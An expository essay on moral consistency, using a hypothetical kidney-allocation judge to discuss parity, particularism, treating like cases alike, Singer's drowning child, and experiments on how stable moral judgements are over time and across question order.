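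Many philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard cases are themselves indeterminate, as Chang acknowledges in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* On their view, "has a stronger claim" has borderline cases, much as "bald" does. Chang replies that stipulation does not settle a hard case the way it settles a borderline one. If we decide to count a man with a few hairs as bald, there is nothing further to find out, but if the judge merely stipulates that A's claim is stronger, how the two claims really compare still seems open.

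Who is right makes little difference to the judge's consistency. Either way, if she says on Monday that A's claim to the kidney is stronger and on Thursday that B's is, she has made at least one mistake. If A and B are on a par, she may choose either, but neither claim is stronger and she would be wrong on both days to say that one of them must have the kidney. If it is vague whose claim is stronger, neither of her statements is definitely false, but at least one is false however we make "stronger claim" precise.

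Chang's view may also give a judge some reason to stick with a permissible choice. A University of Oxford article that applies the view to medical decisions recommends deliberating and actively choosing instead of leaving the matter to chance. By choosing, people commit themselves to caring about some of the values at stake more than others. A judge who decides on Monday to give waiting time more weight, and abandons this on Thursday for no reason, has not really made that commitment.

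Switching can also do harm even when each choice is permissible. Suppose the judge picks patient B on Monday, then reconsiders and picks patient A on Thursday, and the delay shortens A's life by a month. If the patients were on a par on both days, neither choice was wrong. But the result is worse for A, and no better for B, than if she had chosen A on Monday.

### Particularism

Particularists think that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, their best-known representative, holds that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In one of his examples, someone borrows a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to the friend. If the borrower then learns that the friend stole it from a library, having borrowed it is no longer a reason to return it to the friend.

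The same reason can also strengthen a claim in one case and weaken it in another. A long wait usually strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney. But if he joined the list early by faking his test results, each extra year adds to his unfair advantage, and his long wait may count against him. A judge who favours long waits in most cases but penalises this one is still being consistent.

This loosens like-case consistency in practice, because no short list of features can guarantee in advance that two cases are alike. Suppose patient C matches patient A in age, waiting time and expected benefit, and patient D matches patient B in the same respects. The judge chooses A over B but D over C. Someone who thought that these three features always counted in the same way could accuse her of treating like cases differently. Dancy would first ask what else was true of the patients, because another fact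 might have changed how the waiting times counted.

Particularism is compatible with supervenience, since Dancy does not claim that two cases could be identical in every non-moral respect and still differ morally. If waiting time counts for one patient and against another, some other non-moral difference must explain why, and here the fraud does. Particularism can therefore justify different answers only when the cases differ in a relevant non-moral respect, even if they look alike. It does not justify the kidney judge's different answers, because the patients on Thursday are the same people, with the same histories, as on Monday.

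Critics complain that particularism lets a careless judge excuse inconsistent answers, since she can always claim that some unnoticed detail made the difference. The best reply is that she still has to say what the detail was and why it mattered in that case, and nobody has to believe her if she can't. But the complaint is partly fair, because a particularist cannot show that she is inconsistent just by pointing to the features that two cases share.

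### Changing one's mind

A judge may also give a new answer because she has learned something or thought of a better argument. In his essay "Self-Reliance" (1841), the American writer Ralph Waldo Emerson called a foolish consistency "the hobgoblin of little minds". He urged people to say plainly what they think today and to do the same tomorrow, even if it contradicts what they said before. He was right to attack loyalty to past opinions for its own sake.

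A change of this kind can excuse a judge who gives different answers to identically worded questions. She remains stable, because a new argument is a relevant change. If the facts about the patients are the same, the argument from truth still shows that one of her answers was wrong, but it may have been the first.

A judge can correct a wrong answer only by changing it, so improvement requires reversals. Suppose each pair of patients has one right answer, and the judge gets 70 out of 100 pairs right this year and 90 of the same 100 next year. She must have reversed herself on at least 20 of them.

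Drift is change without a reason, and from outside it can look like a real change of mind. A judge who has really changed her mind should be able to name a relevant consideration that she had missed or underrated. She should also withdraw her old answer.

Her other verdicts provide a better test than her explanation. If she has come to think that waiting time matters more, this should show wherever it conflicts with something else. Suppose she reverses herself on 20 pairs. If she has really changed her mind about waiting time, nearly all 20 should move towards the patient who has waited longer. If each reversal was equally likely to go either way, the chance that 18 or more would go in that direction is only about 1 in 5,000. A one-way shift does not prove that she had a *good* reason, because a hint from the surgeon could have the same effect. It is evidence against random drift. (Whether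 people's changes of moral view usually have reasons behind them is a question for experiments.)

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, points out that any method that lets people abandon past judgements in the light of new considerations also lets unscrupulous people pass off dishonest justifications as honest changes of mind. A test of consistency could prevent this only by requiring the judge to keep every past verdict, which would also stop her from correcting mistakes.

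### Tolerated inconsistency

Suppose the judge has given verdicts on 100 separate pairs of patients and is 95 per cent confident of each. If her errors are independent, the chance that she is right about all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. It seems reasonable for her to believe each verdict and also to believe that at least one is wrong, although those 101 beliefs cannot all be true. This is the preface paradox, with verdicts in place of the claims in a book.

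The best reply is to describe her state of mind in degrees of confidence. She can coherently be 95 per cent confident of each verdict and 99.4 per cent confident that at least one is wrong. Someone who prefers to talk of plain belief can deny that a person who believes each of many claims ought to believe that they are all true. Williams says something similar about Mary, who ought to keep each promise but not both. Either way, the judge's attitude is rational, and it would be a mistake to make her abandon good verdicts just to remove the inconsistency.

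The paradox does not excuse the kidney judge's reversal. "A must have it" and "B must have it" cannot both be true, so her confidence levels in the two cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, and she cannot be 95 per cent confident of each. If any set of claims cannot all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100 per cent. When each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the set must therefore contain at least 20 claims. So a judge can reasonably accept an inconsistency among many verdicts that each have a small chance of error, but not one between two verdicts on the same question.

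Sayre-McCord gives a different reason for tolerating untidiness, although he does not defend contradictions. He calls a moral theory coherent if its principles are consistent, a path of justification connects each principle to all the others, and together they answer every moral question the theory recognises as legitimate. His clearest example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do as much good as possible. He assumes that the correct moral theory is coherent, but argues that we should not demand coherence of the theories we work with now.

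1. Any moral theory that we develop will fall short of the fully correct one.
2. Any two different coherent theories about the same subject are incompatible.
3. The fully correct theory is coherent.
4. So any coherent theory that we develop about the same subject will be incompatible with the correct one.

Premise 2 depends on completeness. Sayre-McCord counts theories as different if they require or justify different actions, or give different reasons for the same actions. Since a coherent theory answers every question, any difference between two coherent theories becomes a conflict. A theory that is merely consistent can leave questions open, so it may be incomplete without being wrong. He compares this with physics when there was evidence for both the wave and the particle theories of light. Physicists who insisted on a coherent theory would have had to accept one of them, although neither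 could account for all the phenomena.

An inconsistent theory does even worse by his standard, because it is incompatible with every other theory, including the correct one. His argument therefore doesn't excuse the kidney judge for contradicting herself about the same two patients. At most it excuses some differing verdicts on cases that look alike. She need not have a complete theory to explain why she treats two similar cases differently, but her reasons must still be plausible and consistent with one another.

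Sayre-McCord argues that a justification is no good if we have independent grounds for thinking it wrong, and that the coherent theories now available are plainly inadequate to the complexity of moral life. He is responding to the suggestion that a coherent theory might still give people good reasons, since a belief can be justified even if it is false.

A better reply is that "wrong" in Sayre-McCord's conclusion means wrong somewhere, and a theory that is wrong somewhere can still be the best guide available. Suppose a complete theory gives the right verdict in 95 out of 100 kidney allocations. A more cautious theory gives the right verdict in 60 and no verdict in the other 40. The judge still has to decide those 40, and if her unaided judgement is right in 30 of them, she ends up with 90 right verdicts. She would have done better with the complete theory, even though only the cautious one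 is compatible with the truth. This leaves open whether any real theory is that accurate. Sayre-McCord clearly doubts it, but he allows that it is reasonable to pursue coherence in the hope of finding better theories.

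## Must different cases that are alike be judged alike?

The judge chose patient A over B and patient D over C, even though C matched A and D matched B. She has not reversed her judgement about anyone, because the four patients are different people. Her critics would say that she broke the rule "treat like cases alike", which philosophers have repeated since Aristotle. Lawyers use this rule to argue that a court should follow an earlier decision, and moral philosophers use it to argue from a case people agree on to one they don't.

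### The charge of emptiness

In "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982), the American law professor Peter Westen argued that the rule that like cases be judged alike has no content of its own. Any two patients are alike in some ways and different in others, so nobody can apply the rule without a standard for which likenesses matter. If the standard is that a kidney should go to whichever patient will gain more years of life from it, the judge can see that her two choices were alike. But the standard also determines whom she should pick each time, and she could have applied it twice without comparing the cases. Westen concluded that the rule is meaningless without a standard, and that having a standard makes the rule superfluous. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's demand that lawyers and moralists banish equality as an explanatory norm.

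Defenders of the rule can accept that equality is insufficient by itself. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, in his reply to Westen, *In Defense of Equality*, argued that Westen had proved only this obvious point. He thought equality was still necessary, because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters.

The second half is true of a judge who never makes mistakes. If she decides each case correctly, like cases will get like verdicts without any comparison. A fallible judge can learn something from the comparison, because it takes less knowledge to see that two cases are alike than to decide either of them. Suppose everyone agrees that only age, waiting time and expected benefit matter. They can then tell that two choices with the same values on all three are alike, even if they don't know who should win when the older patient has waited longer. Westen's objection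 overlooks this because it assumes that a standard for what is relevant is also a standard for deciding, which is often false.

An observer who knows only what is relevant can therefore find errors. If the judge decides two matched choices differently, and neither is a tie, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, just as when she gives opposite answers to the same question.

The rule also seems to explain some complaints that have nothing to do with error. Suppose the hospital gives a few free parking passes only to white families. A black family has a serious complaint even though no family was entitled to a pass. Westen could fairly say that the family has a right that race should not decide who gets benefits, but that is a right to equal treatment. Chemerinsky seems right here that Westen merely hides equality under a different label.

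### Decisions that reasons leave open

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, looks for legal cases in which the rule would affect the decision independently of other reasons.

1. If the reasons that apply to two like cases settle both of them, those reasons produce the same decision each time, and the rule has nothing left to do.
2. If the reasons do not settle them, a court that decides the second case differently has not misapplied any reason.
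3. Coherence requires only that courts apply their reasons consistently.
4. So the second court is not incoherent, and any duty to follow the first decision needs another ground.

His simplest example is a prison sentence. One court gives an armed robber ten years, although nothing about the crime favours ten over eight or twelve. Another court then gives twelve years to a man whose robbery was the same in every relevant respect. Both sentences are within the proper range, so neither has to be wrong.

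Marmor's other examples involve incommensurable values and vagueness, which can also leave an individual choice open. A court may have to choose between a ruling that does more for economic efficiency and one that does more for the environment, when there is no reasoned way to rank the two. It may also have to decide whether a borderline act was dishonest. For example, teachers sometimes encourage a troubled pupil by exaggerating his talents, and nobody can identify the point at which this becomes dishonest.

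The argument is more convincing for the robbers than for the teachers. Two courts can impose different sentences without contradicting each other, because sentencing is an act rather than a claim. But a finding that an act was dishonest is a claim. If another court finds an exactly similar act honest, one of the findings is false wherever we draw the boundary, just as one of the kidney judge's two claims about whose case is stronger must be false. The courts could avoid this by saying openly that they are choosing where to draw the line for legal purposes.

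### Grounds for following an earlier decision

The robber who got twelve years can complain that the other man got ten, but not that twelve is too many. Marmor doubts that this raises a real issue of justice, but he sees some value in equal sentences because they reassure the robber that the judge was not prejudiced against him and publicly affirm his equality before the law. Marmor thinks these reasons are usually weak. Published judgments and appeals may be better safeguards against prejudice, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. He allows that the reasons are stronger where a particular prejudice, such as racism, is a real danger.

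Marmor may underrate the robber's complaint. Two years in prison is a heavy burden, and nothing about this man explains why he should bear it when the other robber did not. But matching the first court's sentence is an odd remedy. If that court had happened to give twelve years, every later robber would have to get twelve as well, and none of them would be better off. Fairness between the robbers is a better argument for a public guideline, set in advance, than for copying whichever court ruled first.

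Predictability is a stronger reason to follow past decisions, because people who depend on a court need to plan. Marmor points out that this argument can become circular, because people can legitimately expect courts to follow their past decisions only if courts already tend to do so. One reply is that courts ought to encourage such expectations where they are useful. Tax is a good example, because people should be able to work out what their business will cost them, but sentencing is a poor one, because the criminal law does not exist to help robbers weigh the punishment for a robbery against its proceeds.

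Predictability also has a drawback. If later courts must copy the first court's preference for efficiency over the environment, nobody finds out how the opposite ruling would have worked. Marmor adds that different populations may reasonably prefer different rulings when reasons do not rank one ruling above another.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a more ambitious ground, which he called integrity. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a state should act on a single coherent set of principles towards all its citizens, even if they disagree about what justice requires. His evidence was how people react to what he called checkerboard laws. Suppose a country is divided over abortion, and its parliament forbids abortion to women born in even years but permits it to women born in odd years. Each side gets about half of what it wants. Someone who thinks abortion is murder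 should prefer this law to one that permits every abortion, just as it is better to rescue some of a tyrant's prisoners than none. Yet nearly everyone would find the law unacceptable. Dworkin argued that this is because the state would need a principle to justify one half of the law and would have to reject that principle to justify the other half.

Integrity does not help the robber much. "Punish armed robbery in proportion to its seriousness" fits both ten years and twelve, so neither court has to reject a principle that the other relied on. In the environmental rulings, however, if one court puts efficiency first and another puts the environment first in cases that are alike in every relevant respect, the state is applying opposite priorities to two sets of citizens. That looks rather like a checkerboard, although it is the kind of variety that Marmor thinks may be useful. Dworkin would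 also have questioned Marmor's starting point, because he believed that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer.

Marmor accepts a limited role for coherence. Suppose courts have often protected the weaker party to standard-form contracts, for example by striking out unreasonable clauses that exempt a company from liability. A new case concerns the damages that such a contract fixes in advance. The earlier reasoning doesn't strictly cover this, but a limit on those damages would fit well with it. Marmor says this argument needs a large body of earlier rulings, because any two rulings that don't contradict each other cohere under some further assumptions.

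*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that actual systems of precedent require courts to treat unlike cases as alike in order to serve other goals. Likeness cannot justify that requirement. It is also not clear that equality gives a court a reason to repeat a mistake, and Peters, in *Foolish Consistency*, argues that equality fails as a substantive norm for judges. Predictability is the most plausible of the other goals, so the duty to follow past decisions should be strongest where people have made plans based on them.

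### Reasoning from one case to another

The rule has a different use for someone trying to find mistakes in her own moral views. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this use moral consistency reasoning. They offer it both as a description of how people revise their moral judgements and as advice on how to do so.

*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) recounts their main example, which comes from Norway under Nazi occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The mother admired him but decided they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder them all if they discovered him. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She was repelled by the thought of anyone surrendering Marius, and could find no relevant difference between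 him and Jan. The family decided to help Jan.

"Surrender Jan" and "don't surrender Marius" do not contradict each other, because they concern different people. Campbell and Kumar call responses to two similar cases practically inconsistent when they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were one and the same. The mother holds strictly contradictory views only if she also believes that the cases do not differ in any relevant way and that such cases call for the same verdict.

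The method therefore needs a pair of cases that seem alike, and Paulo considers this a serious restriction. Most moral problems come one at a time, so a reasoner has to remember or invent a second case before she can begin. The method also does little to help someone torn between two duties. Paulo's example is a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. Both answers seemed right to the student, and neither conflicted with a verdict he had given on a similar case.

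### The drowning child

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument of this kind in 1972. A child is drowning in a shallow pond, and a passer-by could easily wade in, though it would ruin her clothes. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for her to walk on. Yet many people think it acceptable to spend a similar sum on luxuries when the money could save a starving child abroad. Paulo applies Campbell and Kumar's model to this example, and in that model the reasoning has five steps.

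1. Each case prompts a quick, intuitive verdict: the passer-by must save the drowning child, but people need not give money to save the starving one.
2. Slower, conscious thought notices that the cases are similar and looks for a difference that might justify the two verdicts, such as distance.
3. The reasoner asks herself whether that difference seems to matter. If it doesn't, she feels the conflict and wants to resolve it.
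4. She either revises the verdict that now seems less tenable, which ends the process, or proposes another difference.
5. If she proposes another difference, she tests it on a new case, and the process begins again.

To test whether distance matters, suppose a woman is watching the pond by camera from another country and can save the child by paying for a remote-controlled lifebelt that costs as much as her clothes. Most people would probably say she should pay. This suggests that distance usually matters because it affects what we know and can do. But the American philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that nearness can strengthen a duty to rescue even when everything else is equal.

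One objection is that many other people could also help the starving child, whereas the passer-by was alone. Singer anticipated this objection and changed the pond case so that other people near the water could help but do nothing. He held that their failure does not release the passer-by from her duty, and it is hard to disagree with him about that case.

Critics also point out that she can see the child and knows she can save him, while a donor has to trust a charity. Suppose the water is murky and her chance of finding him is only one in two. She should surely still ruin her clothes to try. If her chance were one in a million, she might reasonably walk on. Certainty therefore makes some difference, but uncertainty excuses a refusal to give only if aid is very unlikely to work. People seem to reason this way about real donations. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, cite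 a review of over 500 studies that found people give more when they believe their gift will be effective.

Repetition is a more damaging difference. The passer-by saves one child and goes home, but a donor who has saved one child could save another tomorrow. The cases would match if the passer-by found another child in the pond every day. It would still be wrong for her to ignore them all. But many people would say that once she had given up most of her money and free time, it would be acceptable for her to stay at home sometimes.

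If they are right, the comparison supports a duty to give something, perhaps a good deal, without settling how much. Singer goes further with his general principle that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone may accept the comparison and still doubt that principle, since the case of a single child in a pond doesn't test the principle's most demanding consequences.

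### Which verdict should change?

Even if nobody can find a relevant difference between the pond and the famine, the reasoner can consistently conclude either that she must give to famine relief or that the passer-by may let the child drown. Nearly everyone prefers the first conclusion because they are much surer that the passer-by must save the child than that they may keep their money. People revise the verdict they are less confident in, but the one they keep could still be wrong.

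Suppose the judge wrongly refuses a kidney to a man because he has been in prison, then rightly gives one to a woman with the same record and the same need. When a colleague points out the conflict, the judge decides she was too lenient with the woman, and from then on she refuses everyone with a criminal record. Her verdicts are now consistent but worse than before.

Suppose a judge finds 100 conflicts between matched cases, and in each conflict one verdict is right and the other wrong, so that 100 of her 200 verdicts are right. If she keeps the right verdict in 70 of the conflicts and extends it to the matching case, she finishes with 140 right verdicts. If she keeps the right one in only 30, she finishes with 60. Both approaches remove every inconsistency, but her verdicts improve only if she keeps the right one more than half the time. If she has overlooked a relevant difference between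 two cases, both of her original verdicts may have been right, and revising either would then create a mistake.

Kumar and Campbell recognise that not every change is an improvement. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) reports their view that consistency reasoning tends to improve moral beliefs when people have accurate factual beliefs and social surroundings that let them reason fruitfully together. Kumar and Campbell mostly mean facts about what members of other groups are like and how much harm they suffer. Kumar and May also admit that moral reasoning can lead to moral regress, and think it works better among people who have different experiences but trust and respect one another.

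This works well against errors that rest on false beliefs. Someone who defends factory farming because he thinks pigs feel less pain than dogs may change his mind when he learns otherwise. It helps less when people agree on the facts. A man who knows that pigs suffer as dogs do, and sees no relevant difference, could make his views consistent by deciding that cruelty to dogs is acceptable too. Only his confidence that cruelty to dogs is wrong prevents this, and he had that confidence before he compared the cases.

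Rehren and Blunden also doubt that the evidence for the claim is good. Kumar and Campbell relied partly on experiments in which people judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save five: pushing him in front of a runaway trolley, or switching the trolley onto his track. People who judged the push first were more likely to rate both acts the same, and Kumar and Campbell suggest that they were treating like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit the result. They add that in the experiment they examine most closely, the order of the cases changed ratings of the switch by only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

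Rehren and Blunden are equally sceptical about the historical evidence, such as the decline of prejudice against gay people. Nobody has the data needed to show that consistency reasoning caused this change. The data would have to show that the same people first learned new facts and then changed their moral views, and that no third factor, such as education or social pressure, explained both. They conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, not that Kumar and Campbell are wrong.

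*Fallible but improvable* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its main experiment, 1,313 people each rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, then rated them again. At first, the ratings of the two cases differed in 62 per cent of pairs, although a difference of one point on the six-point scale was enough to count. In the second round, people removed the difference completely in 46 per cent of those pairs and left it unchanged in 30 per cent. They completely removed 52 per cent of the differences when they saw both cases on one screen, compared with 38 per cent when they saw the cases separately.

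Other people may also help. In two experiments with British samples, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people spotted inconsistency in someone else's moral judgements more often than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*). This fits the idea that the method works best in conversation, as it did between Marius and his mother.

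Together these experiments make it plausible that people revise their verdicts to treat like cases alike, at least within a short online study. *Fallible but improvable* concludes that reconsideration lets people improve their judgements, but its experiment measured only how closely the two ratings in a pair agreed. Someone who first rated one case 2 and the matching case 5 could remove the difference by changing either rating, and would get the same score whichever rating had been right.

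## How often do moral answers change when nothing relevant has changed?

To measure how often the kidney judge changes her answer, an experimenter has to ask her the same question at least twice. The gap should be long enough that she doesn't simply repeat a remembered answer, but short enough that she is unlikely to learn anything relevant in between. Experiments of this kind suggest that people hardly ever change their answers to easy moral questions, but often change their answers to hard ones within days. Other experiments show that changing the wording or order of questions can also change people's moral answers, even among professional philosophers.

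### The same dilemmas a week later

In 2023, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published one of the most direct tests. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The participants rated the act in each story from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same six acts again. The experimenters changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise.

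On average, 49 per cent of people changed their rating of a given dilemma. Many of these were changes of degree, such as a move from 6 to 7. But 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, favouring the sacrifice in one week and opposing it in the other. This figure ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across dilemmas. Another 6 per cent moved onto the midpoint, and 5 per cent moved off it.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 means that the first ratings predict the second exactly and 0 means that they don't predict them at all. Erik Helzer and colleagues had reported the same figure in 2017 and called people's judgements highly consistent. However, they had correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, and averaging hides reversals that cancel out. Correlations are a poor measure of reversals in any case. If everyone's second rating were one point higher than their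 first, the correlation would be 1, even though some people would have crossed the midpoint or landed on it.

The reversals were spread across many people, with 54 per cent reversing themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma, independently of the others, about 60 per cent would have done so (1 − 0.86⁶). The reversals were therefore only slightly more concentrated in particular people than chance would make them.

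Some of this change must be measurement error, meaning that the rating changed but the judgement behind it did not. A person who was undecided in both weeks might give a 3 and then a 5. Measurement error can't explain most of the reversals, because the average one covered 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. There is also little sign that people felt surer the second time and used the ends of the scale more. If they had, ratings that stayed on one side of the midpoint should have moved outwards, but only 45 per cent of those that changed did.

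Artificiality is harder to deal with. Critics of such experiments argue that people don't take stories about runaway trolleys seriously enough to judge them as they would a real emergency. If so, people may be steadier in real life. They could also be less steady, since real decisions come with pressures that an online questionnaire lacks. Answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable compared with answers to other test questions. When researchers used a standard questionnaire to ask people twice how far they agreed with general moral statements, the correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. The comparison is rough because the studies used different intervals and rating scales.

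### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked everyone back after another week to see whether new arguments had prompted the reversals. In this third session, 241 people gave usable answers.

Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16 per cent said this had changed their mind about any dilemma. Those people accounted for 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two sessions, barely more than their share of the sample. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, because people often don't know why their judgements changed. Still, if reflection had caused most of the reversals, the people who reported changing their minds because of it would probably have accounted for a larger share.

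Reflectiveness did not clearly predict consistency either. Participants answered questionnaires about how open they were to opposing evidence and how much they enjoyed hard thinking, and they worked on maths problems where the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. None of these scores predicted whose ratings would change. There were two faint effects on reversals, with people who enjoyed hard thinking reversing slightly more often and people who did well on the maths reversing slightly less often. The questionnaire on enjoying thinking was a poor measure, since answers to its five questions were only weakly correlated with each other.

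The odds of reversing an answer between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for people who had already reversed their answer to the same dilemma between the first and second. Someone who has changed her mind for a reason should usually keep her new view, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took this as evidence that most of the changes were not reasoned.

Hard cases alone could produce this pattern. Suppose each person finds 28 per cent of dilemmas so difficult that she answers them as randomly as a coin toss, and always gives the same answer to the rest. She will reverse herself 14 per cent of the time, as people did in the experiment. Any dilemma she reverses on must be difficult, so she has a 50 per cent chance of reversing on it again. If she does not reverse on a dilemma, there is only about a one in six chance that it is difficult, so her chance of reversing on it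 next time is about 8 per cent.

Simple slips would have the same effect. Suppose she has a firm view of every dilemma but marks the wrong side of the scale 7.6 per cent of the time. She will again reverse herself 14 per cent of the time. When two successive answers to a dilemma differ, one of them was a slip, and it is equally likely to have been the first or the second. If it was the second, she will probably return to her real view a week later, and the experimenter will record another reversal. Her chance of reversing again is once more 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent if she had not reversed the first time.

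The statistical analysis allowed for some people and some dilemmas being less stable overall, but it could not allow for one person finding a particular dilemma hard. The repeated reversals therefore don't show why people wavered. They are evidence against people having mostly changed their views for good, because people who had settled on a new view would not have gone back so readily. But people may still have had reasons for their answers. Someone torn between two strong considerations could find one more convincing this week and the other next week, and give a sincere reason each time.

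None of the three checks is strong alone, but together they make it likely that most of the reversals were not reasoned changes of mind. They do not show what caused the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not record people's moods, tiredness or surroundings, any of which might have differed from one week to the next. A better test would supply reasons for changing a verdict, for example by giving some participants arguments against their verdicts between sessions.

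### Easy and hard kidney choices

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be difficult, but experimenters can make a choice between two kidney patients as easy or as difficult as they like, so these choices are better for testing how much difficulty matters. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave online volunteers such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were new each time, but six appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their details reordered.

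The larger of their two experiments produced usable answers from 52 people, who saw each of the six pairs twice in a session. Three pairs were easy. In one, both patients had waited equally long, but patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 10. A had an elderly dependent and B had none. A would be able to work 30 hours a week, while B would not be able to work at all. A was overweight and B was morbidly obese. Over 99 per cent of answers favoured A. The other three pairs involved trade-offs. In one, A had waited two years longer than B and had an elderly dependent, but B would gain 20 years of life to A's 10 and could work twice as many hours. Answers split 53 to 47.

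The experimenters measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient they chose more often. This share averaged between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on the hard pairs. Some people always gave the same answer to a hard pair, while others split evenly, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six.

These percentages are not comparable with the 14 per cent of people who reversed themselves on a sacrificial dilemma. Stability is the share of a person's answers that favour the patient she chooses more often, so it cannot fall below 50 per cent. If the kidney judge picks A in 17 answers out of 20, her stability is 85 per cent, but two of her 20 answers drawn at random would conflict about 27 per cent of the time. Across a group, the conflict rate is lower than a calculation from the group's average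 stability would suggest, because some members always give the same answer. Even so, a week-to-week comparison of the hard kidney choices would probably find more reversals than the headline figure of 12 to 14 per cent.

Slips of the finger are unlikely to explain the changed answers. After each choice, a window told participants which patient was about to receive the kidney and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Haste doesn't explain the changes well either. When people went against their usual choice on a hard pair, they took longer than when they stuck to it (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair that split 53 to 47), and their slower answers were no more stable overall.

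Difficulty fits the evidence better. People wavered most between two patients when their choices about other patients implied that they gave the two nearly equal priority. This was a correlation, and Boerstler and colleagues did not claim it showed that difficulty causes wavering. Some of the wavering may also have been harmless, because participants who considered two patients tied had to pick one and could not answer that either would do. We can't tell from the choices alone how much of the wavering was of this kind.

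Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and they described each patient by eight features instead of five. They designed the repeated pairs to vary in difficulty, from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each. By the same measure of stability, people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so less often on pairs with a single trade-off. As before, people's answers were less stable when they found a pair difficult and when they took longer to decide. Answers were also less stable among people who took more features into account.

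The 404 were a minority of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, because most dropped out before a third session. Those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious, or just more willing to judge another 60 pairs for pay. They were also lay people with nothing at stake, and transplant doctors might be more consistent. Sinnott-Armstrong worked on both kidney experiments and the dilemma study, so the three studies are not independent checks. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they used different questions, scales and intervals.

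### Changing the order for philosophers

Most people have never thought hard about trolley problems. Philosophers who rely on intuitions about such cases could reply that we can learn little about trained judgement from laypeople's inconsistent answers, just as we can learn little about a grandmaster from a beginner's mistakes at chess. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and adds that it is fairly easy to test.

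Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of well-known moral cases affects how people judge them. Two of the cases involved sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pushing him into its path (Push) or by diverting the trolley onto his track (Switch). Among philosophers who read a case like Push first, 73 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent of those who read Switch first.

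The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. It is the usual justification for treating Push as worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. They seemed to have chosen a principle to match verdicts that the order had already influenced. Order also affected whether philosophers endorsed a principle about moral luck, but not whether they endorsed one about acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers, it affected endorsement of the principle about acts and omissions but not the one about moral luck.

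The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. To encourage reflection, the experimenters told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and imagine how they would respond to other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Instead of Push, some participants read a variant called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody has to touch him.

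| Share rating the two acts as equally good or bad | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. It looked larger among specialists in ethics, but that difference could easily be chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect were no less affected than those who did not. People who had to reflect took about twice as long and were less inclined to rate the two acts alike, so reflection did change their answers, but it did not reduce the order effect.

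The order of the cases mainly affected ratings of Switch. On a seven-point scale from good to bad, people gave it an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Ratings of Push changed by only about 0.3 points. This is probably because people have a firm view of Push but not of Switch, so they adjust their answer about Switch to fit the one they have just given about Push, much as Kumar and Campbell suggested.

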